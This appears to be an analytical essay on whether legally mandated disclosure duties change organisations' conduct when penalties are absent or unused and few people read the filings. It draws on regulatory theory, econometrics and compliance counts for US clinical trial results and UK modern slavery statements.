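# Do Mandatory Disclosure Rules Work Without Penalties or an Attentive Audience?

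## What a disclosure duty is, and what it means for one to work

A disclosure duty is a legal obligation to publish information or report it to an authority. The information can be the sodium in an over-the-counter medicine, the contaminants in a town's tap water, a trade union's spending or the pay of a chief executive. Unlike most other regulation, a disclosure duty does not restrict the underlying conduct. A factory that must report its releases of toxic chemicals may keep releasing them unless another rule forbids it.

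Disclosure rules are common. In *An Unlikely Policy Innovation*, a chapter of their book *Full Disclosure* (2007), Fung, Graham and Weil counted 133 final US federal rules from 1996 to 2005 that worked through disclosure. Almost a quarter concerned finance and about 23 percent consumer products. The earliest case known to Dalley, in *The Use and Misuse of Disclosure as a Regulatory System* (2007), dates from 1360, when an English rule against selling fish in secret replaced one that fixed the price. California and New York have recently written disclosure duties into their laws on the most capable AI models.

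Researchers have been much less enthusiastic about disclosure than legislators. Kwoka and Dupey (2021), in *Targeted Transparency as Regulation*, describe the findings as mixed at best, with some scholars concluding that disclosure has little effect or that its costs far exceed its benefits. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about what people mean when they say a duty "works". The hardest case for disclosure is when nobody penalises an organisation for failing to disclose and nobody outside it reads what it publishes.

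### Disclosure duties, conduct rules and soft law

A disclosure duty could replace almost any conduct rule. Kwoka and Dupey point out, for example, that a law can forbid pollution or make companies report how much they pollute, and that it can ban gifts to public officials or make officials document the gifts they receive. Disclosure is still regulation, though. It costs money, and it can force an organisation to find out things it did not know about itself.

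Dalley explains that lawmakers like disclosure duties because they avoid most of the work of regulating conduct directly, which requires identifying the harmful behaviour, showing that the rule will change it, and showing that the benefits outweigh the costs. A disclosure duty leaves the decision about behaviour to whoever reads the information. She also suggests that regulated groups may have become better at using the legislative process to avoid direct regulation. The popularity of disclosure is therefore weak evidence that it changes anything.

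Scholars use the terms "information regulation" and "targeted transparency" for a government's use of disclosure duties to change conduct. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, distinguish this from freedom-of-information laws, which open existing government records as an end in itself. Information regulation has a specific goal, such as less pollution or fewer cases of food poisoning, so one can ask whether it reached that goal.

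Soft law, by contrast, consists of codes, guidelines and commitments that state what an organisation ought to do without binding it in law. Láncos (2019) quotes what may be the most cited definition, which she credits to Snyder: rules of conduct in instruments that lack legally binding force but may still have practical effects. Soft law has no agreed boundary. Eliantonio, Korkea-aho and Mörth (2023), in *Introduction to Research Handbook on Soft Law*, treat it as a continuum. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, offer a way to place a rule along that continuum, based on how precise the rule is, how strongly it obliges, and how far it delegates interpretation and enforcement to a third party.

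On that scale, a disclosure duty without a penalty is an odd mixture. It binds the organisation to file, often in precise terms, but nobody has a specific power to enforce it, and it does not regulate the conduct being disclosed. A voluntary safety commitment covers conduct in detail but is not binding. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) mentions an example of each. AB 2013, a Californian law of 2024, requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary, and companies signed them at a summit in Seoul the same year.

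### Filing is one outcome and conduct change is another

Filing means producing the report the duty requires, complete and on time. Conduct change means a change in the practice the report describes, such as lower emissions, narrower pay gaps or safer testing. A count of filed reports measures only filing, but people on both sides of the debate tend to cite such counts as if they settled whether conduct had changed.

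Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) name the two shortfalls in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*. There is an "enforcement gap" when companies do not accurately make the disclosures a law requires, and an "impact gap" when disclosure does not change developers' practices or public understanding. They add a "specification gap", when the required information could not serve the law's purpose even if companies supplied it faithfully. Their running example is AB 2013, which requires a developer to state whether its training data include personal information. Someone who reads that statement still cannot tell whether the data include their own.

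Filing and conduct change come apart in both directions. Organisations can publish policies and reports that display conformity while their practice stays the same, which sociologists of law call symbolic compliance; greenwashing is the familiar case. Conduct can also move before anyone has filed anything. Congress created the Toxic Release Inventory, a public register of factories' chemical releases, in 1986, and Kwoka and Dupey recount that executives of some large companies promised cuts of up to 90 percent before the first reports were due. (A promise is not a cut, of course.)

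The reported number can also mislead. Weil and colleagues warn that hospitals required to disclose some aspects of patient safety may discourage high-risk patients from coming in. The published figures would then improve without anyone getting better care, and a study that used those figures to measure conduct would count this as a success. Leuz and Wysocki (2016), reviewing research on financial reporting, list measuring disclosure itself among the field's difficulties.

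A duty can also succeed at something other than changing conduct. Dalley points out that US securities law requires companies to disclose mainly so that traders can price shares, and only secondarily to improve corporate behaviour. Officials can use filings too. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argues that knowing what developers do helps a government design policy and target its limited enforcement resources. These are good reasons to require disclosure, but they don't show that it can replace a rule on conduct, which it can do only if conduct changes.

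### Degrees of backing, degrees of audience

"Penalty", like "works", is ambiguous. It can mean the fine or court order that enforces a disclosure duty when an organisation fails to file or files falsely, or it can mean a punishment under some other law for the conduct the filing describes. For example, a plant that lawfully releases a large quantity of solvent and reports all of it owes nothing, while a cleaner plant that never sends in its report can be fined.

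The effects of the two kinds of penalty are hard to separate when a filing can reveal that the filer broke another rule. American water suppliers must send their customers an annual report on contaminants, and separate rules cap many of the same contaminants. If the water gets cleaner after the reports begin, the cause may be the caps rather than pressure from customers. A supplier that exceeds a cap also has another reason to file late or vaguely, because the report would reveal the violation.

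The penalties behind a disclosure duty vary. A law may set no penalty for failing to file, set one that the authorities never use, or set one that they enforce. The audience, meaning people outside the organisation who might read the disclosure and act on it, also varies. Sometimes nobody reads the disclosure. Sometimes people read it but have no way to put pressure on the organisation, as when a household learns of contaminants in its tap water but cannot switch to another supplier. In other cases, readers can buy elsewhere, sell their shares, sue or campaign.

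| Penalty for not filing | Nobody outside reads, or nearly nobody | Readers without a lever | Readers who can act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Almost empty | Training-data summaries under California's AB 2013 | Governments' emissions reports under the Paris Agreement |
| Available but unused | Confidential reports to California on AI models that developers use in-house | UK modern slavery statements, in the law's first decade | UK gender pay gap reports, in their first years |
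| Applied | Privacy notices under EU data protection law | US annual reports on tap water | US listed companies' financial filings |

Several of these placings are open to argument. Under the Paris Agreement, the compliance committee is non-punitive, and other governments and voters can act on the reports, but the pressure they apply varies a lot. California's confidential AI reports go to state officials and not to the public; Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) call them "private periodic reports" in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*. The California law took effect only in January 2026, so its place in the middle row may not last. A campaigner could fairly object that readers of slavery statements do have a way to apply pressure, through publicity.

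The table also leaves out the regulated community as a possible readership. This community consists of the organisations under a duty, their professionals and their trade bodies, who may read each other's filings when no outsider does.

### Why the top left cell is almost empty

A duty with no penalty and no readers would give the clearest test of whether disclosure does anything by itself. Reports that a legislature orders from an agency and then forgets come close. Companies, however, may still face penalties under other laws when a disclosure law has none. In the United States, knowingly lying to the federal government about something material is a federal crime, whichever statute prompted the statement, and consumer protection law forbids companies to deceive their customers. AB 2013 has no penalty of its own, but California's general law on unfair competition lets the attorney general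 sue businesses over unlawful practices.

Laws on false statements apply to lies but mostly not to silence. A company whose disclosure duty carries no specific penalty may therefore risk more by filing something untrue than by filing nothing. Under such a duty, missing reports and thin, carefully worded ones seem more likely than bold lies.

Firms may also face the background threat of law, the prospect that binding rules will follow if disclosure or soft law fails. Political scientists call this the shadow of hierarchy. In *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, Héritier and Lehmkuhl (2008) describe how legislators threaten adverse legislation unless the affected parties change their behaviour, and how firms respond according to how likely they think the legislation is and what form they expect it to take. In *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, Héritier and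 Eckert (2008) studied voluntary environmental agreements in European industry and found that the threat of legislation prompted firms to regulate themselves. Summarising that work on the paper and PVC industries, Héritier and Lehmkuhl add that carrying out the agreements required at least a weak threat, and that monitoring by campaign groups was not enough.

Legislators do sometimes follow through on the threat of regulation. Suijs (2019) gives the example of hedge funds, which failed to head off regulation by becoming more open and ended up under new laws in the United States and Europe. Similarly, investors asked for more information about executive pay, companies did not supply enough of it, and from 1992 the US securities regulator imposed ever more disclosure rules. An industry that files reports nobody reads may therefore be doing so to head off a future law.

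Researchers cannot remove that prospect, but they can compare, for example, the same duty before and after regulators start to fine people, or the same filings before and after they become easy to find. Such comparisons show the effect of a little more enforcement or readership. Estimating what would happen with neither requires extrapolation, and the data are thinnest where enforcement and readership are lowest.

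### Natural experiments and difference-in-differences

It is hard to measure how much effect a disclosure duty has. Organisations that disclose voluntarily may have the least to hide, so comparing them with those that don't is a poor test. Comparing one group before and after a new duty is not much better, because its emissions or pay gaps may have been shrinking anyway. A natural experiment compares organisations affected by a rule change with unaffected ones, using the latter as a guide to what would have happened without the rule.

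The usual calculation is difference-in-differences. Suppose a new law makes large factories publish their emissions and leaves small factories alone. These figures are invented, in average tonnes per factory:

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factories under the duty | 100 | 80 | −20 |
| Factories outside it | 60 | 54 | −6 |

In this simple case one can work the estimate out by hand from the four averages, as *Two-stage differences in differences* (2022) notes:

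(80 − 100) − (54 − 60) = −20 − (−6) = −14

If the large factories had followed the same path as the small ones, they would have gone from 100 tonnes to 94. They went to 80, so this method's estimate of the duty's effect is a reduction of 14 tonnes.

The 14-tonne estimate assumes that, without the law, the average emissions of the two groups would have moved in parallel. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) calls this the parallel trends assumption. *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) points out that it is untestable, because nobody can observe what the large factories would have done without the law. Researchers usually check whether the groups moved in parallel in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more plausible but still unproven. The estimate also depends on whether the trends are assumed to be parallel in tonnes or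 in percentages. The small factories cut their emissions by 10 percent. If the large factories would have made the same percentage cut without the law, they would have reached 90 tonnes, and the estimated effect shrinks from 14 tonnes to 10.

The method also doesn't determine which outcome to put in the table. *How to Disclose?* (2026) applies it to the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, which introduced a policy on disclosing the use of AI in August 2023 (a company's rule, not a law). The outcome is how well projects raised money, which measures the audience's reaction but doesn't show whether creators changed their use of AI.

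Disclosure duties can cause the method to underestimate their effect in two ways. *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) lists "no anticipation" among the method's conditions, meaning that the group under the rule has not already responded when the researcher takes the "before" measurement. Companies that clean up ahead of their first report break this condition. If the large factories had already come down from 110 to 100 tonnes because they expected the law, the true effect is 24 tonnes, but the calculation finds 14. The small factories might also respond, for fear that the law will reach them next. If that fear caused 4 tonnes of their 6-tonne reduction, the calculation again finds too small an effect.

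Studies can just as easily overstate a duty's effect. *An Unlikely Policy Innovation* traces most targeted transparency policies to perceived crises, such as stock market crashes and chemical accidents. A crisis also brings pressure from customers, insurers and inspectors, which tends to fall on the same large companies that the duty covers. A difference-in-differences estimate will include the effects of that pressure in the duty's estimated effect unless the comparison group faced the same pressure.

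## Theories of why disclosure would change conduct

A difference-in-differences estimate can show that conduct changed after a disclosure duty took effect, but not why. The reason matters when nobody enforces the duty or reads the filings. Unread filings can't change conduct through customers' reactions, but they may still change it if preparing them makes managers measure something for the first time. Scholars have proposed at least six explanations, and more than one can apply to the same law.

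### Readers act on what they learn

In the most developed account, conduct changes because outsiders read the disclosure and make different choices. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes an "action cycle" of six steps and says it can break at any of them. A law sets up the disclosure system, organisations publish new information, users take it in, and users act on it. The disclosers then notice that users are behaving differently, and they respond.

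A disclosure policy can complete every step of the cycle and still fail to achieve its aim. Fung and colleagues say that a policy has "effects" when people change their behaviour, and is "effective" only when those changes significantly advance the policy's aim. Congress required nutrition labels in 1990 to reduce heart disease and other chronic illness. If shoppers ignore the label and buy cookies based on price and taste, the label has no effects. If they switch to cookies that are low in calories but high in saturated fat, it has effects but doesn't reduce heart disease. It is effective only if enough of them choose cookies low in saturated fat.

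Most people won't go looking for information. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, argue that it changes decisions only when it becomes "embedded" in people's existing routines for making them. The information must help users get something they want, reach them in a usable form when and where they decide, and be simple enough for them to understand. The book's best example is Los Angeles County, which has required restaurants to display a hygiene grade in the window since 1998. The grade condenses a hundred criteria into an A, B or C, and customers see it at the door. The same grade would be of little use in a town with one restaurant. The colour-coded terrorism alerts that the Bush administration introduced in 2002 were just as simple, but people didn't know what to do when the alert was orange. The American Prospect's *Sunlight Solution*, which discusses the book, adds another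 of the book's conditions, that people must be able to agree on how to measure performance.

How a company responds to disclosure also depends on its own routines. It is more likely to respond if its readers' reaction affects profit, market share or reputation, and if managers can detect the reaction, interpret it correctly and act on it. A carmaker whose rollover-prone model is selling badly may need three or four years to redesign it. A cereal company may blame falling sales on a rival's advertising when shoppers want less sugar. Weil, Fung and colleagues (2005), in *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies*, use the term "double-sided embeddedness" for information becoming part of both readers' and companies' routines, and call it the most important condition for a transparency policy to work.

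Of the eight American policies that Fung and colleagues rated, only restaurant grades and corporate financial reports scored high for how well users had absorbed the information. The Toxic Release Inventory scored low because its figures bear on few everyday decisions and take expertise to interpret. Yet Fung and colleagues credit it with leading manufacturers to cut their overall releases, even if some may have switched to unlisted chemicals or only changed how they estimated releases. Part of the explanation may be that managers try to predict how customers, employees or investors will react, which would explain why executives promised cuts before the first reports were due. It is harder to see why companies would keep expecting a reaction if none came.

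One could test the audience account by moving the disclosed information somewhere more visible, such as from a government database to a shop window, while keeping the duty and the penalty the same. If the account is right, conduct should improve after the move, especially where readers can switch to a competitor.

### The firm compares filing with a fine

The penalty account needs no reader except the authority that collects the filings. A firm files when silence would cost it more. Adding whatever an audience might do to a silent firm gives this condition for filing:

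cost of filing + cost of what it reveals < (probability of a sanction × size of the sanction) + what the audience charges for silence

A hypothetical manufacturer must report accidents at its plants. Preparing the report costs $20,000. The accident record is poor, and customers who read it will withdraw orders worth $50,000 in profit. The fine for not filing is $300,000, but the authority catches only one non-filer in 20, so the expected fine is $15,000. If the manufacturer doesn't file, customers who look for the report will suspect the worst and withdraw orders worth $60,000 in profit.

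| | Cost of filing and revealing | Cost of silence | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customers read reports and punish silence | $70,000 | $75,000 | Files |
| Customers read reports but don't notice silence | $70,000 | $15,000 | Stays silent |
| No customer reads anything | $20,000 | $15,000 | Stays silent |

The audience affects both sides of the inequality. When nobody reads the reports, a firm loses no orders by staying silent, but it also loses none by filing a bad report. Filing is therefore easier to enforce without readers. In the last row, the authority could get the firm to file by catching one non-filer in 14, whereas in the middle row it would have to catch about one in four.

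It is also unlikely to make the plants safer. Suppose $40,000 of new equipment would prevent the accidents and save the $50,000 in orders. In the first row, the firm would buy the equipment and file a clean report, for $60,000 in all. In the last row, it has no reason to buy it, because no customer will know. If fines are the only incentive, raising them should increase the number of filings without changing conduct, unless some other law punishes what the filings reveal.

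The account is strongest where an authority has money, staff and large fines. From 2015 to 2019, the US securities regulator took an average of 822 enforcement actions a year, with $1.164 billion in penalties and $2.908 billion in gains that offenders had to hand over (Franke and Simons, 2023). *Enforcement and disclosure*, the paper that gives these figures, defines the expected penalty as the probability of detection times the penalty. In its model, a higher chance of detection produces more compliance than a larger penalty does, because a firm caught hiding a value must also publish it.

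### Buyers treat silence as bad news

An older argument in economics suggests that buyers can force disclosure without any law, a result called unravelling. Grossman made the argument in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). In *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2009), Milgrom returned to such "persuasion games", in which sellers influence buyers by choosing which verifiable facts to show them.

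Suppose four equally common kinds of seller offer products worth $40, $30, $20 and $10. Each seller knows what its product is worth and can prove it at no cost. A buyer who knows nothing about a product will pay the average value of the products it might be.

| Sellers still silent | What buyers pay a silent seller | What the best of them gains by disclosing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $40, $30, $20, $10 | $25 | $15 |
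| $30, $20, $10 | $20 | $10 |
| $20, $10 | $15 | $5 |
| $10 | $10 | Nothing |

The $40 seller won't accept $25, so it discloses. The average among the rest drops to $20, which gives the $30 seller a reason to disclose, and so on down. Eventually only the worst seller is silent, and buyers know from its silence that its product is the worst. Sellers also have a reason to improve their products, since each earns what its product is worth.

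Real markets don't work this neatly, and small changes to the example show why. Suppose proof costs $6, perhaps for a laboratory test. The two best sellers still disclose, but unravelling stops there because the $20 seller would clear only $14 after paying for the test and gets $15 by keeping quiet.

Or suppose that half the sellers of each kind have never tested their product, and buyers know this. A seller may now be silent because it has no test result to disclose. Sellers who know that they have a $20 or $10 product can therefore stay silent too, and buyers, who can't tell them from the untested sellers, will pay them about $22.

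The assumption about buyers matters most for an unread filing. Buyers must notice that a seller has said nothing and think less of the seller for it. If they keep paying $25 for anything undisclosed, the $20 and $10 sellers gain by staying silent. If they read nothing, even the $40 seller gets $25 whatever it publishes, so no seller has a reason to disclose. The argument also depends on suspicion lowering what buyers will pay. People who live beside a chemical plant may care a great deal about its emissions, but they usually aren't its customers, so their suspicion doesn't reduce its sales.

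Where the assumptions hold, a disclosure law should make little difference. Good and middling performers will have published before it passed, so the new filers should be the worst, and even they should file without the threat of a fine. A law can make more difference where proof is expensive or silence is easy to excuse. For instance, it can require every seller to run the test, so that no seller can excuse its silence by saying it never tested.

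### Stronger enforcement can crowd out voluntary disclosure

Buyers' suspicion and official penalties can also get in each other's way. Franke and Simons built a formal model of a market in which a law requires some firms to disclose while others may do so voluntarily. Firms' values are spread evenly over a range, which runs from 0 to 100 in the example below. Some firms have no information about their own value, and investors can't tell those from firms that are hiding something. The law covers only bad news: a firm that knows its value must disclose it if it lies below a threshold, *A*. (Accounting rules are often lopsided in the same way, on the principle of conservatism.)

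A firm of value *v* that breaks the rule faces this probability of detection:

*q* × (*A* − *v*) / *A*

Here *q* is the intensity of enforcement, and the risk of being caught rises as the hidden news gets worse. A firm that the authority catches must publish its value and pay a penalty of *ρ* times the amount by which investors were overvaluing it.

If *ρ* is 1, the firm stands to lose by being caught exactly what it stands to gain by escaping. It will therefore comply only if the chance of detection is at least one half. More generally, the firms that comply are those with values below

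*A* × (1 − 1 / ((1 + *ρ*) × *q*))

When *ρ* is 1 and *q* is one half or less, this is zero or negative, so no firm complies. A penalty that only takes back the gain has no effect if even the worst offender has at least an even chance of escaping.

The next table uses invented values in the model. The threshold is 20, *ρ* is 1, and half the firms do not know their own value. The entries describe the firms that do.

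| Enforcement | Disclose as the law requires | Silent illegally | Silent legally | Disclose voluntarily |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No duty at all | None | None | Below 41 | Above 41 |
| *q* = 0.6 | Below 3 | 3 to 20 | 20 to 43 | Above 43 |
| *q* = 1 | Below 10 | 10 to 20 | 20 to 45 | Above 45 |
| Perfect | Below 20 | None | 20 to 46 | Above 46 |

As enforcement gets stronger, more of the worst firms disclose. This raises the average value of the firms that stay silent, so investors pay more for a silent firm. A firm worth 44, which would have disclosed under weak enforcement to avoid being priced with the worst firms, now does better by staying silent.

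Franke and Simons conclude from a numerical version of the model that stronger enforcement makes the market less transparent overall, but this doesn't hold for every set of values. In the table above, raising *q* from 0.6 to 1 increases the share of informed firms whose value becomes public, including those the authority catches, from about 64 percent to 68 percent. Crowding out occurs in this example, but it is smaller than the gain in compliance. Franke and Simons also find that investors' average pricing error falls, because less bad news is hidden among the silent firms.

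Crowding out can happen only if an audience marks firms down for staying silent, because otherwise there is no voluntary disclosure to lose. In a market with attentive investors, the model implies that tougher enforcement should bring more of the required reports and fewer voluntary ones from firms that were previously just good enough to disclose voluntarily. Franke and Simons give the example of a company's uncertain liabilities. More firms would record them as provisions in financial reports, where the rules require it, and fewer would mention the remote ones in earnings guidance, where disclosure is voluntary.

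### The discloser changes itself

Disclosure might also affect the people who have to produce it. In *Disclosure: Psychology Changes Everything* (2014), Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman reviewed research on disclosure requirements and concluded that in many cases the requirements have little effect on the recipients of the information but significantly change the behaviour of those who provide it, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse.

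Disclosure could change conduct by teaching managers about their own operations. Somebody has to collect the figures for a report, and those figures may surprise the managers. A plant that has never tracked its solvent might discover that it loses $80,000 worth a year to evaporation (an invented sum), and fix the leak to save money. Fung and colleagues list plant managers among the readers of the toxic release data, along with environmental groups and regulators, and mention that owners and managers of industrial plants use the data to set their own goals.

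Managers may also behave better because they feel watched. Loewenstein and his co-authors call this the "telltale heart effect", after Edgar Allan Poe's story of a murderer who confesses because he is convinced that the police can hear his victim's heart beating. A manager who signs off an embarrassing figure may imagine a journalist or a neighbour reading it and correct the problem behind it, even if nobody ever reads the figure. Disclosure can also make conduct worse. An adviser who has told a client about a conflict of interest may feel freer to give biased advice.

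The two mechanisms would have different effects. If managers are learning from the figures, a confidential report should work as well as a published one, and so should a rule that made firms measure but not report. Firms that already had the figures shouldn't change at all. If managers feel watched, publication matters even when no one reads the report, but the effect should fade as years pass and no one responds.

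Learning also has a limit. A manager who finds wasted solvent has a financial reason to act regardless of regulation, but she has no such reason if she finds that the cheapest process is also the most dangerous. Still, this is the only one of the six accounts on which a duty to disclose could improve conduct without penalties or readers.

### Persuasion with a sanction in reserve

Ayres and Braithwaite, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), proposed that regulators should start with persuasion and punish only firms that don't respond. They drew the regulator's options as a pyramid with persuasion at the base, where most cases begin and end. Warning letters come next, then civil penalties, then criminal penalties, and at the top the suspension or loss of the firm's licence. The regulator moves up the pyramid when a firm resists and back down when it cooperates.

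The enforcement pyramid assumes that firms obey for different reasons. Many obey because they think they should or because they value their reputation, and a regulator who starts with a fine can lose their goodwill and make them resist. Others obey only when it is profitable. They would exploit a regulator who used only persuasion, and the willing firms might stop obeying too once they saw this. In Ayres and Braithwaite's view, the severe sanctions at the top make the gentle ones at the bottom work, even if the regulator hardly ever uses the severe ones.

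A low number of fines therefore doesn't necessarily mean that firms risk little by not filing. Suppose 1,000 firms owe a report. On the due date 900 file, another 95 file after a warning letter, and the authority fines the remaining five. Every firm that ignored the letter was fined, and a manager who receives the letter will consider that probability. Only one firm in 200 was fined overall, and using that figure as the probability of a sanction in the filing inequality would understate the manager's risk.

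If firms responded only to the average rate of fines, a penalty that the authority almost never applied would have nearly the same effect as no penalty. If Ayres and Braithwaite are right, the effects differ a great deal, and repealing the unused penalty would cause filing to decline. The difference lasts only as long as firms believe that the regulator would move further up the pyramid, and they have little reason to believe this of an authority that has never sent a letter. The background threat of law can work in a similar way, with a legislature in the regulator's place.

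Escalation works better against missing reports than against poor ones. An authority with a list of the firms that must report can easily see which haven't filed, but it needs inspectors to find a misleading report that is complete and on time. Ayres and Braithwaite also worried that regulators who negotiate with an industry for years end up on its side. They proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator and a place in the negotiations, so their approach also relies on an audience to check the regulator.

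### Unread disclosures and filings for show

Sceptics doubt that outsiders react to disclosure at all, or that their reaction would change the discloser's conduct. Ben-Shahar and Schneider, two legal scholars, make the first argument in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). They argue that mandated disclosure asks too much of lawmakers, who have to choose the right information, of disclosers, who have to present it well, and of recipients, who have to read it, understand it and use it to decide better. Weakness at any step is enough to defeat the policy, and the recipients' step is usually the weakest.

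Part of their explanation is that a single disclosure is often too long to absorb and competes with all the others that people meet in a day. Lawmakers add new ones without considering how many already exist. Shortening the forms helps less than one might hope, because the underlying choice, such as a mortgage or a course of treatment, is still complicated. Many people would also rather not make such decisions themselves. Information can fall short even when the reader's own health is at stake. American employers must provide safety data sheets on hazardous chemicals, but Fung and colleagues cite a study in which workers understood only about 60 percent of what the sheets contained. Many of the workers who did understand them would still have found it daunting to change jobs or persuade managers to use other chemicals.

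Consumers may not need to read disclosures if specialists do it for them. Few shareholders study company accounts, but brokers and other intermediaries do, and Fung and colleagues rate financial disclosure among the policies whose information users have absorbed best. They make a similar point about the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975, which Congress strengthened in 1989. The Act makes banks report their lending by race, gender, income and area. These figures are of little direct use to somebody applying for a loan, but community groups, economists and bank regulators used them to document racial discrimination, and advocacy groups then negotiated with particular banks to change their practices.

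This reply is a good one, but it holds only if somebody pays the specialists or gives them another motive, and if they have some way to press the discloser. Investors will pay for analysis that helps them make money. It is less clear who will pay for a close reading of reports on a harm that affects many people slightly, or on one that hasn't happened yet. Specialists also have their own interests. Fung and colleagues note that an environmental group that depends on subscriptions may exaggerate a risk. The reply and the sceptics' argument therefore lead to different expectations about a form that consumers don't read. A shorter and clearer form is the best hope if consumers are the only possible readers, but a long technical filing may work better if specialists can read it, because it gives them more to analyse.

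Meyer and Rowan's objection is harder to answer by giving disclosures better readers. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the two sociologists argued that organisations adopt many of their formal policies and departments because society regards them as proper, whether or not they help with the work. Adopting them brings legitimacy, which in turn brings money and support. But these policies often conflict with the work or with each other. Organisations cope by keeping their formal policies separate from their daily work, which sociologists call decoupling, and by not inspecting the results too closely.

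By this argument, compliance with a disclosure duty becomes symbolic when a company's compliance department writes an excellent annual report but has almost no contact with the factory. No one need be lying, since the report may describe policies that exist and committees that meet. Edelman's later fieldwork on how employers handle civil rights law builds on this idea.

Firms can decouple what they disclose from what they do even when they face fines and attentive readers. A penalty for not filing will make them file, and an audience that wants to see a policy will get one and may reward the firm for it. Filings should then multiply and grow more alike across an industry while conduct stays the same. The gap between filings and conduct should be widest where outsiders find results hard to check.

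## Counts of who complies when penalties are absent or unused

Many organisations don't comply even symbolically, because they don't file the required reports. Researchers, auditors and campaigners have counted filings under several disclosure laws whose penalties the authorities rarely or never apply. Between about an eighth and a half of the required reports were missing, depending on the law and the year.

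When a disclosure law's penalties are absent or unused, far more organisations file than the very few that would if only the expected fine mattered. It is harder to say why they file.

### Clinical trial results

The clearest case is the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, an American law that requires the sponsors of certain clinical trials (the companies, universities or agencies in charge of them) to post results on a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov. Results are due within one year of the day the last participant is measured for the trial's main outcome. If sponsors withhold unfavourable results, doctors will think treatments work better than they do.

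The government took a decade to settle which trials the Act covered. Results from the first trials under the clarified rule were due in January 2018. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each trial with overdue results.

For *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) downloaded all 316,342 trials on the registry in September 2019 and identified 4,209 that were covered by the reporting rule and had results due. Sponsors had posted results on time for 40.9 percent of these trials, and on time or late for 63.8 percent. The on-time share had been flat since July 2018.

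By then the daily fine had risen with inflation to $12,103, so a sponsor one year late on one trial could in principle have owed about $4.4 million. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement would have raised over $4 billion. They found no public record of the FDA enforcing any part of the rule.

So nearly two thirds of trials had results even though no sponsor had been fined for failing to report. Large, experienced sponsors complied most often. DeVito and colleagues ranked trials by how many trials their sponsor had registered and found that, after adjusting for other differences, the top quarter had about 12 times the odds of on-time results that the bottom quarter had. Companies had about three times the odds of universities and other non-government sponsors. The US government wrote the rule, but its own agencies had the lowest rate of on-time results, at 31.4 percent.

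DeVito and colleagues suggest that experience and good internal procedures help with reporting, which would mean that some reports are missing because of disorganisation. Disorganisation probably doesn't fully explain the missing company reports. Companies' filings rose steeply just before the deadline, but company trials that missed it were more likely than other trials to stay unreported. This may be because companies rarely forget to file, and those that don't file have often decided not to.

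*Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* offers a rough test of whether the duty itself raised filing or these sponsors would have posted their results anyway. Of 1,091 trials linked to seven Californian universities, 46 percent had results on the registry, compared with 77 percent in an earlier study of trials under the Act or a similar mandate from the National Institutes of Health. The paper concludes that mandates seem to raise reporting even when nobody imposes fines. That may be right, but the two groups differ in more than the mandate. Drug companies run many of the trials under the Act, and they report more than universities do.

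A count of trials at British universities has a similar problem. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that, in October 2020, these universities had 1,468 trials on the American registry that still lacked results more than 395 days after completion. The Act required them to report only four. If duties matter, universities should post very few results where no duty applies, but British universities also have less reason to use an American registry.

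The FDA (2026) announced in a press release that 29.6 percent of the studies highly likely to fall under the requirement had no results, compared with 36.2 percent in DeVito and colleagues' 2019 count. The two analyses may not cover the same set of trials. The share of trials with results can also rise without any change in sponsors' behaviour, because those who missed a deadline in 2018 have had years to report late.

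Enforcement has remained light. The FDA sends a "pre-notice", then a formal notice of noncompliance, and may then impose a fine, a sequence that resembles the lower part of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counted 232 pre-notices and eight formal notices from 2013 to April 2026. By July, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* list of notices and penalties still showed no fine against any of the eight recipients. Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that the agency sent two more noncompliance letters in October.

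The lack of fines is partly the FDA's choice. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reports that a campaign group, Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, petitioned the FDA to publish its pre-notices and start imposing fines. The agency agreed to publish the pre-notices but refused to commit to fines, citing its discretion. In March 2026 it instead sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, covering over 3,000 trials, and asked them to comply voluntarily. The number of trials covered was more than ten times the number of pre-notices the FDA had sent in 13 years.

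Publicity without fines has had no visible effect on the overall share of trials reported on time. DeVito and colleagues set up a website that ranks sponsors and identifies each overdue trial. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* continues it. The tracker was already running in 2018, and the on-time share stayed flat through September 2019. That share might have fallen without the tracker, and some sponsors may have responded while others got worse.

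### Modern slavery statements

Unlike filing trial results, complying with section 54 of the UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 can take almost no work. The section requires large organisations to publish a yearly statement of what they have done to keep slavery and human trafficking out of their business and supply chains, but an organisation that has done nothing may lawfully say so. A board must approve the statement, a director must sign it, and the organisation's homepage must link to it, as a minister explained in an answer on Parallel Parliament (2022).

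The Act sets no fine for failing to publish a statement. The government can ask the High Court to order an organisation to produce one, but the law firm Osborne Clarke believes the government has never done so (*Why are fewer businesses setting goals to combat modern slavery?*).

Several groups have counted the results:

| Count | What it measured | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TISCreport, September 2017 | Organisations with no statement that anyone could find | 50.6% |
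| TISCreport, April 2018 | The same | 50.8% (9,627 of 18,939) |
| Independent review of the Act | Eligible firms not complying | Over a third |
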